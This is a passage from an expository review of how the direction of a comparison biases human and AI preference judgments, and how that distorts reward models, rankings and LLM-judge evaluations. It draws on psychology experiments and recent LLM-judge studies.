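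All these figures assume that the better answer comes first in half of the comparisons. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the order effect is 1 and the better answer comes first in 40% of comparisons. The fitted response to quality falls to 0.53 of its true value, compared with about 0.80 under an even split.

### What it learns when one source is always the subject

Developers often compare a new model with an older one. Suppose the question is always whether the new model's answer is better than the old model's. The new model is then the subject of every comparison, and

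P(new model wins) = σ(r_new − r_old + δ)

A scalar reward model has no term for δ, so the gap that best fits the labels is r_new − r_old + δ. If the models are equally good and δ = 0.5, the new model wins 62% of the labels and the learned gap is 0.5. If the new model is worse by 0.3 and δ is still 0.5, it wins 55% of the labels, and the reward model ranks the two in the wrong order.

This can happen only if the reward model can tell the two sources apart from the text of the answers alone. If the new model often uses bulleted lists and the old one writes in paragraphs, the reward model can easily fit the labels by scoring bullets higher. The policy then learns to write more bullets, although raters may have no preference for them. If the answers have no recognizable differences in style, the reward model can't attach the advantage to either source, and the effect acts more like noise.

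A partial imbalance causes a proportionate error. If the new model is the subject in a share q of comparisons and the two models are equally good, its win rate is

50% + (q − ½) × D, with D in percentage points

For δ = 0.5, a 60:40 split produces a false gap of about 0.10, and a 75:25 split produces one of about 0.25. Because the imbalance consistently favours one side, it can do more harm than the shrinkage under perfect randomization, even if it looks minor in a dataset's documentation.

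Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help separate a direction effect from a difference in quality. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a closely related result about AI judges that favour elaborate answers. Adding any amount to the score of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from the bias attributed to the judge leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. They confirmed this on 48 sets of real judgments, where collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much of the elaborate answers' advantage came from quality and how much from bias. Similarly, when the new model is always the subject, an analyst can raise all its scores by 0.5 and set δ to zero without changing any prediction.

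Cai and colleagues give a rule for when a set of comparisons can separate a constant order effect δ from the scores. The comparisons must connect all the answers, and at least one closed loop must have a nonzero total. A closed loop starts at one answer, follows a chain of comparisons and returns to that answer. Each step adds +1 to the total if it leaves from the subject and −1 if it leaves from the referent.

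If every comparison has a new answer as the subject and an old one as the referent, every loop alternates between +1 and −1, so its total is zero and δ can't be estimated. Asking about one pair in both directions makes δ estimable, because it creates a two-step loop with a total of 2. Comparing two of the new model's answers with each other does too, because the loop from the first new answer to the second, then to an old answer and back to the first, has a total of 1. But even with these extra comparisons, a developer who trains an ordinary scalar reward model on the pooled labels, with no δ in the formula, will still get distorted scores.

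### Balanced totals can hide an imbalance

A dataset can have equal numbers of labels in each direction and still favour one source. Liu and colleagues note that the protection balancing provides depends on balance within each judge and each comparison, which equal overall counts don't guarantee. The problem is worse if the direction effect changes sign with the quality of the answers.

Suppose a new model and an old one are equally good. Half their pairs are good and half are bad. Being the subject adds 0.5 to a model's score in good pairs and subtracts 0.5 in bad ones. The new model is the subject in 80% of the good pairs but only 20% of the bad ones, so each model is the subject in exactly half of all pairs.

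| | New model is the subject | Direction effect | New model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pairs | 80% | +0.5 | 57% |
| Bad pairs | 20% | −0.5 | 57% |

The new model is usually the subject when that helps and usually the referent when being the subject would hurt, so the reward model learns a false gap of about 0.30 in the new model's favour. A check of the overall counts would not detect this. If δ were instead a constant +0.5, the new model would win 57% of the good pairs and 43% of the bad ones. Its overall win rate would be correct, but a reward model that can recognize the two kinds of pair would still learn an error in each.

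Assigning direction at random within every pair prevents these errors, even if δ varies in ways the developer hasn't modelled. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, found similar robustness for position. They had an AI judge compare documents on several features, in random order. The scores barely depended on whether the statistical model used one position coefficient for all the features or a separate one for each.

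Some shrinkage remains, and it is greatest for pairs far from the turning point. With a δ₁ of 0.1, a pair whose mean score is 3 points from the turning point has a direction effect of 0.3, which shrinks small gaps by about 2%. This would rarely matter unless the effect were much larger in preference labels than in Englund and Hellström's data.

### False cycles

A preference cycle occurs when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce it, because A would have to score higher than itself. A direction effect can create a cycle among answers that are equally good. Let δ = 0.4 and ask three questions:

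- Is A better than B? A wins 60% of the time.
- Is B better than C? B wins 60% of the time.
- Is C better than A? C wins 60% of the time.

Each answer is the subject once, and the majority favours the subject every time. Overall, each answer wins as often as it loses, so the best-fitting scalar reward model correctly gives all three the same score.

A more common arrangement does more harm. A program that lists all the pairs from A, B and C will often produce A with B, A with C and B with C. If it always makes the first item the subject, A is the subject twice, B once and C never. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C, which falsely ranks three equal answers. The preferences no longer form a cycle, so the developer can't use one to detect the error.

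*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a general method, the Hodge decomposition, for dividing a set of comparisons into a part that fits a single ranking and parts that don't. In the three questions above, the whole direction effect is cyclic and doesn't change the scores. If one source is always the subject, the whole effect fits a ranking and changes the scores. With the program's list of pairs, part of the effect is cyclic and part of it changes the scores.

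If A is truly better than B and B is better than C, the three questions produce a false majority cycle only when the total gap from A to C is less than δ. Even then, a few labels wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. With one label per question and no direction effect, three equal answers form a cycle 25% of the time by chance. With δ = 0.4, the rate is 28% for the three questions above and 24% for the program's list, so a direction effect can make cycles slightly more or less common.

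### Non-transitivity in AI judges

Researchers have found many cycles in the verdicts of AI judges. The usual term is non-transitivity, which also covers some contradictions involving ties. For example, *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) describes a judge that rates A and B as equal and B and C as equal, but not A and C. This can happen without a cycle if the gaps between A and B and between B and C are each too small for the judge to detect, but the combined gap between A and C is large enough. *TrustJudge* (2025) measures non-transitivity as the share of all groups of a given size, such as three answers, that contain either kind of contradiction.

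Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied two judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. For each instruction, they had the judge compare every pair of answers from three models in both orders, then averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 4% to 6% of instructions when at least one of the three models was clearly better or worse than the others, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive on 21% to 23% of instructions in every group, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places.

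Order effects explain some of these cycles. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive cases than showing each pair once in a random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it gave slightly more, perhaps because averaging left many of its preferences close to 50%, where small fluctuations can decide the winner.

All three models produce a consistent ranking after averaging, apart from random error, so the cycles that remained need a different explanation. A's average win rate is above 50% exactly when the log-odds for A in the two orders add up to more than zero. The order effect cancels out of that sum in the constant and strength-dependent models. In the item-specific model, the sum equals the total of A's two scores minus the total of B's. Xu, Ruis and colleagues also found some cycles on instructions where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts in both orders. They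 suggest that when answers are close in quality, the judge's criteria can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices may combine several rankings, each internally consistent. If a judge uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. This cycle is stronger than the one in the example with δ = 0.4, and it doesn't require sensitivity to wording.

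An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by reversing all three questions while keeping the answers in the same positions. A cycle caused by direction would reverse, so that B beat A, C beat B and A beat C, while one caused by a mixture of rankings would stay the same. The frequency of cycles alone can't distinguish the explanations, since both predict more cycles among close answers. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are also common in ordinary voting when the alternatives are nearly equal.

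### Evaluations against a fixed baseline

Many benchmarks save money by comparing every model with the same baseline model instead of with each other. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 models this way, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. For example, GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo when Llama-3-70B was the baseline, but below it when Claude 3 Opus was the baseline.

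These reversals can occur without a full cycle. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons against each other, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual figure was 72%. Averaging over many prompts can produce such discrepancies even if the judge is consistent on each prompt, because the models may do well on different prompts.

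A direction effect is an unlikely explanation for these results, partly because the experimenters averaged over both orders. Even without averaging, if every candidate is the subject and the baseline is always the referent, each candidate gets the same δ. Changing the baseline then shifts all the candidates' log-odds on a given prompt by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The order also stays the same in the item-specific and strength-dependent models, provided that δ₁ is small enough that a better candidate still has higher log-odds.

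A fixed direction does distort each candidate's standing against the baseline. With δ = 0.5, a model exactly as good as its predecessor appears to win 62% of the time, which a developer could easily mistake for progress.

The choice of baseline can change the ranking if some candidates are the subject of their comparison and others are the referent. Suppose an evaluation script always makes the alphabetically first model the subject, and models A, B and C are equally good. With B as the baseline, A is the subject and wins 62%, while C is the referent and wins 38%. With A as the baseline, B and C are both referents and tie at 38%. Comparing every model with every other, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues recommend, would not correct this if the script still assigned the roles alphabetically.

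## Experiments and surveys that reverse the comparison

Researchers test for a direction effect by asking some people to compare A with B and others to compare B with A, then checking whether the answers agree. The largest disagreements come from very small samples. Surveys of the general public have found shifts of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and several attempts to reproduce the early findings found no effect.

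### Similarity between countries

Tversky and Gati used 21 pairs of countries in which one country was better known to their Israeli students than the other, such as the US and Mexico or Belgium and Luxembourg. They predicted that people would rate the lesser-known country as more similar to the famous one than the other way round. The study had three steps:

1. A group of 68 students picked the more prominent country in each pair, as a check on the researchers' own choices.
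2. Another 69 students chose which of two sentences they would rather use, such as "Mexico is similar to the US" or "the US is similar to Mexico". Between 66% and 99% of them, depending on the pair, made the famous country the referent.
3. Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 20. One group saw each pair in one direction and the other group saw it reversed.

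On average, ratings were 0.42 points higher when the famous country was the referent. For example, the students rated North Korea's similarity to China at about 14.2 and China's similarity to North Korea at 13.1. The article's test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.70 points for the average effect, so the effect was probably real in this sample, but small. Two smaller groups of 23 students rated how different the countries were. They rated the famous country's difference from the lesser-known one 0.63 points higher than the reverse, which also fits the contrast model.

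Aguilar and Medin had much less success finding the asymmetry. In their first experiment, 84 American undergraduates rated 12 pairs of countries and 12 pairs of animals on a nine-point scale. When the list contained only countries and animals, the country pairs averaged 5.48 with the prominent country as the referent and 5.39 with it as the subject. When the list also included tools, drinks and other items, the averages were 5.48 and 5.52, a tiny difference opposite to the predicted direction. Five of the country pairs came from Tversky's earlier work, and these showed no asymmetry either.

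An effect the size of Tversky and Gati's would be about 0.18 points on a nine-point scale, and 84 people might be too few to detect it. But the second experiment had 261 participants and 30 pairs of words, and the average similarity ratings in the two directions again differed by less than a tenth of a point.

That experiment may also help explain why the effect is so hard to find. Some participants listed the features that came to mind while they rated each pair. They mentioned more unique features of the subject than of the referent. In the similarity task, the averages were 57 and 51 mentions per pair. People therefore paid more attention to the subject, as the focusing hypothesis predicts, but the difference was only about 12% and the ratings hardly changed.

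Aguilar and Medin finally found an asymmetry when they asked the same people to rate both directions back to back. Similarity ratings averaged 4.22 with the prominent item as the referent and 3.97 with it as the subject. This design makes the reversal obvious, and some participants may have assumed the two questions called for different answers. Raters who see each pair in only one direction don't get that cue.

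One other team, Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal (1996), did find the effect between groups, in *Is the Self-Concept a Habitual Referent in Judgments of Similarity?* People rated familiar and unfamiliar countries as more similar when the familiar country was the referent, but only if the question put the comparison into words, not if one country simply appeared above the other. Aguilar and Medin then repeated the experiment with the same materials and got a difference of less than a tenth of a point. The difference was still unreliable after they combined two conditions, which gave them twice as many participants as the original. Together with the failed replication in Many Labs 2, these results make it doubtful that reversing a similarity question usually has a noticeable effect.

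### Preferences between items read in sequence

Preferences could depend on direction even if similarity ratings do not. In *The influence of unique features and direction of comparison on preferences* (1989), Houston, Sherman and Baker tested this with pairs of items that were about equally attractive overall. In some pairs, the items shared their bad features but each had unique good ones, and in others, they shared their good features but each had unique bad ones. People read about one item and then the other, and tended to prefer the second when the unique features were good and the first when they were bad.

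The interpretation assumes that people used the second item as the subject, which the wording didn't specify but is plausible. Suppose a rater reads the short egg answer and then the long one. When the rater reaches the long answer's sentence about altitude, they can check whether the short answer mentioned altitude, and will notice that it didn't. They are less likely to notice that the long answer omits the short one's advice to put the egg into cold water, because nothing in the long answer reminds them of it. The second answer's unique features are therefore easier to notice, as the interpretation requires of the subject's features. Bruine de Bruin and Keren (2003), in *Order effects in sequentially judged options due to the direction of comparison*, likewise attribute order effects to the direction in which people compare options they judge in sequence.

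Hodges and Hollenstein used the same approach in *Direction of Comparison in Typicality Judgments*. They asked 82 students how typical two movie stars were of their group, and 153 students how typical two fraternity members were. In other ratings, the two people in each pair were equally typical when judged alone. Students rated the second person as less typical than the first when each had unique atypical features, and as more typical when each had unique typical features. Students who belonged to the fraternities gave similar ratings, so knowing the group well didn't remove the effect.

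In a larger and more recent test, *CHOOSING THE HARD WAY* (Chang, 2024), 435 college students rated two objectively similar restaurants. The direction effect appeared again, but the cancellation effect, in which people discount the features that two options share, did not. Feature matching, the usual explanation, relies on both effects, so this result is better evidence that order matters than that feature matching explains why. Chang also gave the restaurants different prices, and students preferred the cheaper one. Students' tendency to hold out for the best option instead of settling for a good one didn't significantly change the direction effect.

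These experiments all vary the order of the items but not the wording, so they measure position effects. The direction of comparison is a hypothesis about what causes those effects.

If the hypothesis is right, a common annotation layout has two opposing influences on which response raters treat as the subject of the comparison. A one-way scale makes the first response the subject, but reading the responses in order would tend to make the second one the subject. These influences might partly cancel, or raters might follow only one. A developer who found no overall difference after swapping the responses therefore couldn't conclude that neither influence existed.

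### Preferences when the wording names the subject

The experiments by Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann are more relevant to the wording of annotation tasks, because they explicitly make one item the subject of the comparison. *Comparative judgements* (1992), a conference paper from the German survey institute ZUMA, describes a first study in which 30 students each compared several pairs, including tennis and soccer as television entertainment. They answered on a seven-point scale. In one version, it ran from "Tennis is much more exciting than soccer" to "Tennis is much less exciting than soccer". In the other, soccer was the subject of every statement. This format is almost the same as the one-way scale in the egg example.

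When tennis was the subject of the comparison, 35% of students found tennis more exciting and 65% chose soccer. When soccer was the subject, 77% found tennis more exciting and 15% chose soccer. Both times, most students chose the sport that was not the subject. Wänke gives matching figures.

The same students compared their male and female high school teachers. The share who rated female teachers as more understanding was 41% when female teachers were the subject and 9% when male teachers were. The students rated quality of life higher in Denmark than in Greece in both directions, by a larger margin when Greece was the subject.

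Later surveys were larger. In a survey of 415 households in Mannheim, 32% preferred newspaper coverage to television when the question compared the press with television, and 23% did when it compared television with the press. Wänke and colleagues also asked whether traffic or industry caused more air pollution. When traffic was the subject of the comparison, 45% of respondents blamed traffic, and when industry was the subject, 24% did.

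Wänke cites an opinion poll with a similar pattern. When the question compared US foreign policy with Soviet foreign policy, 23% considered US policy morally better, against 8% when it compared Soviet policy with US policy. But Wänke cautions that direction may not be the only cause of this difference.

The table gives values of δ, the order parameter, calculated from these percentages. Each value is half the difference between the log-odds in the two directions. The values are approximate because the calculation counts undecided people as not choosing the item.

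| Judgment | Item is the subject | Item is the referent | Rough δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female teachers are more understanding | 41% | 9% | +0.97 |
| Tennis is more exciting | 35% | 77% | −0.91 |
| The press is better than television | 32% | 23% | +0.23 |
| Traffic pollutes more than industry | 45% | 24% | +0.48 |
| US foreign policy is more moral | 23% | 8% | +0.62 |

Direction can also affect the strength of a judgment. Yamagishi and Miyamoto describe experiments by Dunning and Parpal in which people estimated a larger difference when asked how much more of an outcome one option would produce than when asked how much less the other would produce. The two questions differ in wording ("more" or "less") as well as in subject, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of direction.

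### Tests of the valence prediction

Being the subject of the comparison helped teachers and the press but hurt tennis and soccer. Neither a constant advantage for the subject nor loss aversion alone can explain this. The valence prediction can explain it if respondents were thinking of attractive features of teachers and the press and dull features of tennis and soccer, but nobody measured what they had in mind. *Comparative judgements* acknowledges that the first study gave no way to predict which items would gain.

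The pollution question shows that valence depends on the judgment being made. Exhaust fumes are bad, but they are reasons to call traffic the larger polluter, so extra attention to them increases the share of respondents who choose traffic. Similarly, if a developer asked which of two chatbot answers was more harmful, making one answer the subject of the comparison could draw attention to its harmful features and make raters more likely to select it.

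Wänke's laboratory experiments provide a better test because the researchers chose the features. Participants read descriptions of two unfamiliar clothing stores, A and B, and rated them on an 11-point scale where higher numbers favoured A:

| Stores' features | A is the subject | A is the referent | Change in A's rating from being the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good | 6.2 | 4.8 | +1.4 |
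| Mostly bad | 5.5 | 6.1 | −0.6 |

The effect changed sign as predicted, but it was more than twice as large for good stores as for bad ones. The direction effect is half of each change, or +0.7 points for good stores and −0.3 for bad ones. If the good and bad stores were equally far from neutral, these figures would combine a valence effect of 0.5 points with a constant advantage of 0.2 points for the subject of the comparison. Wänke's article gives only the means, so the apparent constant advantage could be noise.

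The results for stores are consistent with both feature matching and sensation weighting. The results for the mixed pairs used by Houston, Sherman and Baker favour feature matching, but only if the second item was the subject of the comparison.

In another experiment, students compared two candidates for an executive job. Candidate A had five positive features and two neutral ones, while candidate B had three positive and four neutral. Students who compared A with B rated A as clearly more suitable. Those who compared B with A, making the weaker candidate the subject, rated the two as equally suitable.

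Suppose the candidates' positive features were all unique and equally valuable. For B's three features to balance A's five when B is the subject, each of A's must count only 60% as much as each of B's. This is a stronger effect than in Englund and Hellström's estimates, where the referent's weight was about 90% of the subject's. Different materials could explain some of the gap. Chance could also have contributed, because the samples in this series of experiments ranged from only 28 to 106 students.

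### Schnell's failed replications

Schwarz and Scheuring (1988) posed the most direct challenge to this research in *Die Vergleichsrichtung bestimmt das Ergebnis von Vergleichsprozessen*, which asked people to compare their real partner with their ideal partner, or their ideal partner with their real one. People who made the real partner the subject reported being more satisfied with their relationship and less interested in other partners. This fits feature matching, since people who make the ideal partner the subject are more likely to notice what the real one lacks.

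Schnell (1991), *Die Vergleichsrichtung bestimmt nicht das Ergebnis von Vergleichsprozessen*, repeats the title of the original study with "not" added. Schnell ran two independent studies, using the original questions and materials as well as new ones, and found no effect of comparison direction in either. The results looked like chance. Schnell acknowledged that no study can prove that an effect is completely absent, and called for a formal theory of how people answer questions before researchers did more experiments.

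Schwarz, Scheuring and Wänke (1991) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Richtungseffekte bei komparativen Urteilen*, asking in their subtitle which conditions make the effect stronger or weaker. Wänke later proposed that it should be weaker among people who are motivated to judge accurately and stronger among those who are tired. This is reasonable, since a careful person might compare the items in both directions before answering. But if researchers introduce such conditions only after a failed replication, they can excuse almost any result. The proposal becomes useful when researchers use it to predict in advance who will show the effect.

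Schnell's failure also matters because the valence prediction is unusually clear here. An ideal partner's unique features are attractive almost by definition, so researchers don't have to guess what respondents think of them. But relationship satisfaction has many causes besides a comparison made a few minutes earlier. A preference between two answers is a more direct outcome, so the effect of wording on it could be easier to detect.

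### The size of the effect

The tennis result is the most striking in this literature, but it comes from very few people. The percentages are consistent with groups of 17 and 13 students, where 6 of the 17 chose tennis in one direction and 10 of the 13 chose it in the other. If direction had no effect, a difference at least this unlikely would occur about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the 42-point difference runs from about 6 to 65 points, so the effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

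If one more student in the first group had chosen tennis, the difference would have been 36 points and no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An experiment with 15 people in each direction has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 50 points. If the true difference is 10 points, most experiments of this size will not detect it, and those that do will greatly overestimate it.

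The household survey gives a more useful estimate. If its two groups were equal in size, the 9-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 17.5 points, which corresponds to a δ of 0.01 to 0.45. The result is barely significant, and a survey of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

The traffic question provides stronger evidence. The four studies by Wänke and colleagues included 617 adults and 118 students. Even if only 200 people answered the traffic question, in two equal groups, the interval for the 21-point difference would be about 8 to 34 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but one question about pollution is weak evidence of how often other comparisons would show an effect this large.

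The surveys make a δ of 0.2 to 0.5 plausible for some questions, while the failed replications suggest it is close to zero for others. There seems to be no meta-analysis of the preference experiments to show how common each case is. Published studies may also overrepresent pairs with large effects, because researchers choose their examples and journals tend to favour positive results.

A δ of 0.2 between two equally good answers would move an answer's share of the votes from 45% to 55%. To detect it, a researcher would need nearly 400 people in each direction if each person gave one verdict. Asking each person about many pairs, as Tversky and Gati did with their 21 pairs of countries, is more efficient. It also shows whether the effect holds across pairs, which a single question about tennis or traffic cannot do.

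## Experiments on what causes the effect and what weakens it

In experiments that separated the wording of a comparison from the order of the items, the effect came from the wording, not the order. The most detailed written test found a small effect, which was clearest for pairs of things people disliked. Other experiments suggest that the effect grows when people are tired and shrinks when they try hard to be accurate, list their reasons first or judge each item as a whole.

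### Wording and word order

The tennis study changed the order of the sports along with the wording. The questionnaire in *Comparative judgements* introduced them as "tennis and soccer" in one version and "soccer and tennis" in the other, and the sport named first was also the subject of every answer option. The students may have responded to which sport was the subject or to which sport they read first.

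A question such as "Compared with B, is A better or worse?" avoids this problem, because B comes first but A is still the subject. Wänke's 1996 study used both the usual kind of question and questions that named the referent first, and found an effect of direction but not of word order.

Englund and Hellström raise three objections to this study. Interviewers read the questions aloud, so the items were separated in time rather than in space. The unusual wordings may have been harder to understand. Only one of the three judgments was a preference.

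The objection about difficult wording is the least worrying. If listeners had lost track of the roles and started from whichever item they heard first, their responses would have followed word order, but they didn't. The other two objections matter more for reward models because annotators usually read the answers on a screen and the label records a preference.

### Arrows and worded statements

Englund and Hellström found an order effect in 2012. They printed two items, such as "apple" and "pear", on the left and right of a page, and people chose a phrase such as "I like more than" to join them into a sentence. People tended to favour the left item in attractive pairs and the right item in unattractive ones.

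The left item was the subject of the sentence, but its position could also have contributed to the effect. People comparing the lengths of two lines sometimes give the left one more weight. There is also some evidence that the right half of the brain, which receives input from the left side of the visual field, processes emotional material more efficiently.

In 2013 they ran two experiments to find out which explanation was right. Both used the same 24 pairs of everyday things, and each used a different group of psychology students at Stockholm University:

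1. The students compared the two items in each pair on a six-point scale with no neutral option. For each student, the experimenters picked 12 pairs at random to show in one order and showed the other 12 in the reverse order.
2. The students filled in two unrelated personality questionnaires.
3. They rated every item separately, from "like greatly" (3) to "dislike greatly" (−3).

The first experiment, with 168 students, kept the left-right layout but removed the worded comparisons. Each answer option gave a strength of preference and an arrow pointing to the preferred item, so neither item was the subject of a sentence. The second experiment, with 174 students, restored the worded comparisons and printed one item above the other, with the upper item always the subject.

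Englund and Hellström used the separate ratings to estimate how much weight each student gave to each position, as the sensation-weighting model requires.

| | Arrows, items left and right | Worded statements, items above and below |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of the left or upper item | 0.756 | 0.72 |
| Average weight of the right or lower item | 0.761 | 0.65 |
| Difference | −0.005 | 0.071 |
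| 95% confidence interval for the difference | −0.025 to 0.015 | 0.045 to 0.097 |

With arrows, the two positions had almost exactly the same weight, but with worded statements, the subject had about 10% more weight than the referent. The difference between the two experiments is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Wording the statements also brought back the dependence on valence, so the subject's advantage increased with how much people liked the pair. There was no such relationship in the arrow experiment. The next table uses the average preferences that Englund and Hellström published for every pair in both orders. It groups the pairs by average rating and gives the average advantage of the left or upper item, which is half the difference between the two orders, in points on an answer scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

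| Average rating of the pair | Example | Number of pairs | Arrows | Worded statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Apple and pear | 10 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| 0 to 1 | Bus and subway | 6 | +0.06 | −0.07 |
| −1 to 0 | Filth brown and dust gray | 2 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Below −1 | Headache and stomach ache | 6 | +0.04 | −0.20 |

The result is clearest for the six most unpleasant pairs. The referent had the advantage in all six when the comparison was worded, and its average advantage is more than four times the standard error. In the ten best-liked pairs, the subject's advantage is only about twice its standard error. In Wänke's comparisons of clothing stores, by contrast, direction had a larger effect on the good pair.

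A straight line through all 24 worded pairs crosses zero at a rating of about 0.9, so being the subject seems to have slightly disadvantaged even mildly liked things. The students may have had a reference level above zero or a small bias towards the lower item, but the data can't distinguish these explanations.

The effect was largest for wasps and mosquitoes. When wasps were the subject, the students preferred mosquitoes by 0.27 points on average, and when mosquitoes were the subject, they preferred wasps by 0.47. The average preference reversed in five of the 24 pairs, but it also reversed in three pairs in the arrow experiment, where position had no systematic effect. Near-ties often reverse by chance, so counting reversals is a poor way to test for a direction effect.

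### The size of the weight difference

A weight difference of 0.071 is statistically clear but small. Suppose a student rates two items at 2 each. If the reference level and any constant bias are zero, being the subject adds 0.071 × 2 = 0.14 points to an item's advantage. Reversing the wording would therefore move the average answer by 0.28 points, on a scale where adjacent options are one point apart. Even if both items had the highest possible rating, the subject's advantage would be only 0.21 points.

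Individual answers about the same pair had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, much larger than the subject's advantage of 0.14 points. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, that advantage would give the subject about 54% of the votes when both items are equally liked. That corresponds to a δ of about 0.16, a little below the range of 0.2 to 0.5 that seemed plausible from the surveys. Englund and Hellström could detect such a small effect because 174 students each judged 24 pairs, making about 4,200 comparisons.

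The order of the answer options may matter too. In the worded experiment, the weight difference was 0.048 when "much more" was at the top of the list and 0.094 when it was at the bottom. The effect was significant with both orders, but the difference between them could be chance (p = 0.08). In the arrow experiment, the students slightly favoured the item the top arrow pointed to. The left item's estimated advantage in a neutral pair was 0.06 points when that arrow pointed left and −0.02 when it pointed right, so a format that makes neither item the subject can still bias the answers.

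### Gaps in the evidence for wording

The two experiments differed in both layout and wording. Englund and Hellström's earlier study helps separate the two, because it combined worded statements with the left-right layout and also found the effect. None of these experiments combined arrows with a vertical layout. Englund and Hellström argue that vertical position alone is unlikely to matter, citing *Is the Self-Concept a Habitual Referent in Judgments of Similarity?*, in which vertical position made no difference without a directed question. But that experiment was about similarity, so a preference experiment with arrows and a vertical layout would be a more direct test.

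Reading order is harder to rule out. In the worded experiments, the subject was always the item people read first. "I like more than" makes sense only if you start with the upper item, whereas the arrows let people look at the items in any order. The wording might therefore have produced the effect by making everyone read the items in the same order. Wänke's study is the best evidence against this explanation, since the effect remained when the referent came first.

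Order could also have a different effect when each item takes time to take in. Englund and Hellström describe an experiment by Koh (1967) in which listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant musical excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones. As with worded statements, the effect changed with valence, but here the later item seems to have had more weight. A change of sign with valence therefore does not by itself show that wording causes the effect. Reading two long chatbot answers may be more like hearing two pieces of music than like reading the words "apple" and "pear" at a glance.

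Equal average weights also don't prove that every student in the arrow experiment weighted the two items equally. If half of them started from the left item and half from the right, their differences would cancel out in the average. The students' individual weight differences had a standard deviation of 0.13 in the arrow experiment and 0.18 in the worded one. Some of this variation must be noise, since each estimate comes from only 24 comparisons, but some could come from personal habits.

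### Habitual directions

Catrambone and colleagues designed their similarity study to test whether people have a usual direction of comparison when the question doesn't give them one. Earlier research had found that people consider a "typical preppie" more similar to themselves than they consider themselves similar to a typical preppie, so participants compared themselves with other types of person, as well as comparing countries.

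The results for the self matched those for familiar countries. In worded questions, which the researchers called forced comparisons, ratings were higher when the self was the referent. Without a worded question, ratings averaged about as high as in forced comparisons with the familiar item as the referent. The researchers concluded that people habitually use themselves as the referent.

This idea depends on a difference between the two forced directions that Aguilar and Medin later failed to reproduce for countries. Wänke also expects the opposite habit in preferences, where people start from whichever item comes to mind more easily, such as the leading brand or the politician in office, and so make the more familiar item the subject. Wänke presents this as speculation and notes that the context can easily override it. For instance, a few questions about a lesser-known politician could make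 that politician the starting point.

If either account is right, raters asked "Which is better?" may still compare the answers in a particular direction. A rater who knows one chatbot's style well might use it as the standard for judging unfamiliar answers, or do the reverse. These two habits would have opposite effects on the labels.

### Motivation and fatigue

Wänke proposed that when accuracy matters to people, they will compare in both directions and so show a smaller direction effect. Most people would do this when choosing between two job offers, but perhaps not between two breakfast cereals.

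*Comparative judgements* reports a test of this idea with 47 students in Mannheim. The experimenters told half of them that judging accurately from little information predicts social skill and success, and that they could compare their results with established norms afterwards. They told the others that the ratings were only a pilot for another experiment. The direction effect was much smaller among the students who thought the task measured their abilities. If the experimenters divided the students evenly by motivation and direction, each group had only about 12 people, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

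The evidence on fatigue comes from an experiment in which Wänke asked people to compare two felt-tip pens with mostly good features. The question appeared either at the beginning or near the end of a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes. People answered on a scale from 1 (pen A was much less suitable) to 11 (pen A was much more suitable), with 6 as the midpoint.

| Place in the questionnaire | A is the subject | A is the referent | Difference | Average of both directions |
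|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 7.9 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Near the end | 6.9 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 6.1 |

The difference was statistically significant near the end but not at the beginning. Wänke also reports the predicted interaction between the direction of comparison and the question's position. There may still be an early effect, since the 0.6-point difference at the beginning is more than a third of the later one and a small experiment could easily miss an effect of that size.

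The last column also shows that early respondents rated pen A an average of 1.6 points above the midpoint, while late respondents rated it only 0.1 points above. The direction effect grew while the perceived difference between the pens almost disappeared. Pen A was rated better in both directions early in the questionnaire, but near the end it was rated better only when it was the subject. If tired annotators behave the same way, their labels would contain less information about quality and more about the wording.

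However, the experiment varied where the question appeared, not how tired respondents were. The change could also have come from boredom, as Wänke acknowledges, or from something in the earlier questions.

Wänke warns that this could be a problem for conjoint analysis, a market research method that uses a long series of comparisons to estimate how much people value each product feature. If people compare differently at the end of the series than at the beginning, their answers don't reflect one stable set of preferences. Reward models trained on labels from long sessions would have the same problem.

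Very low effort could also remove the effect. According to *Comparative judgements*, a voter who chooses by party alone doesn't compare the candidates' features, so the direction of comparison should hardly matter. The paper therefore predicts the largest effects among people who know something about the items and are moderately motivated. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would show no direction effect, even though the labels would be worthless.

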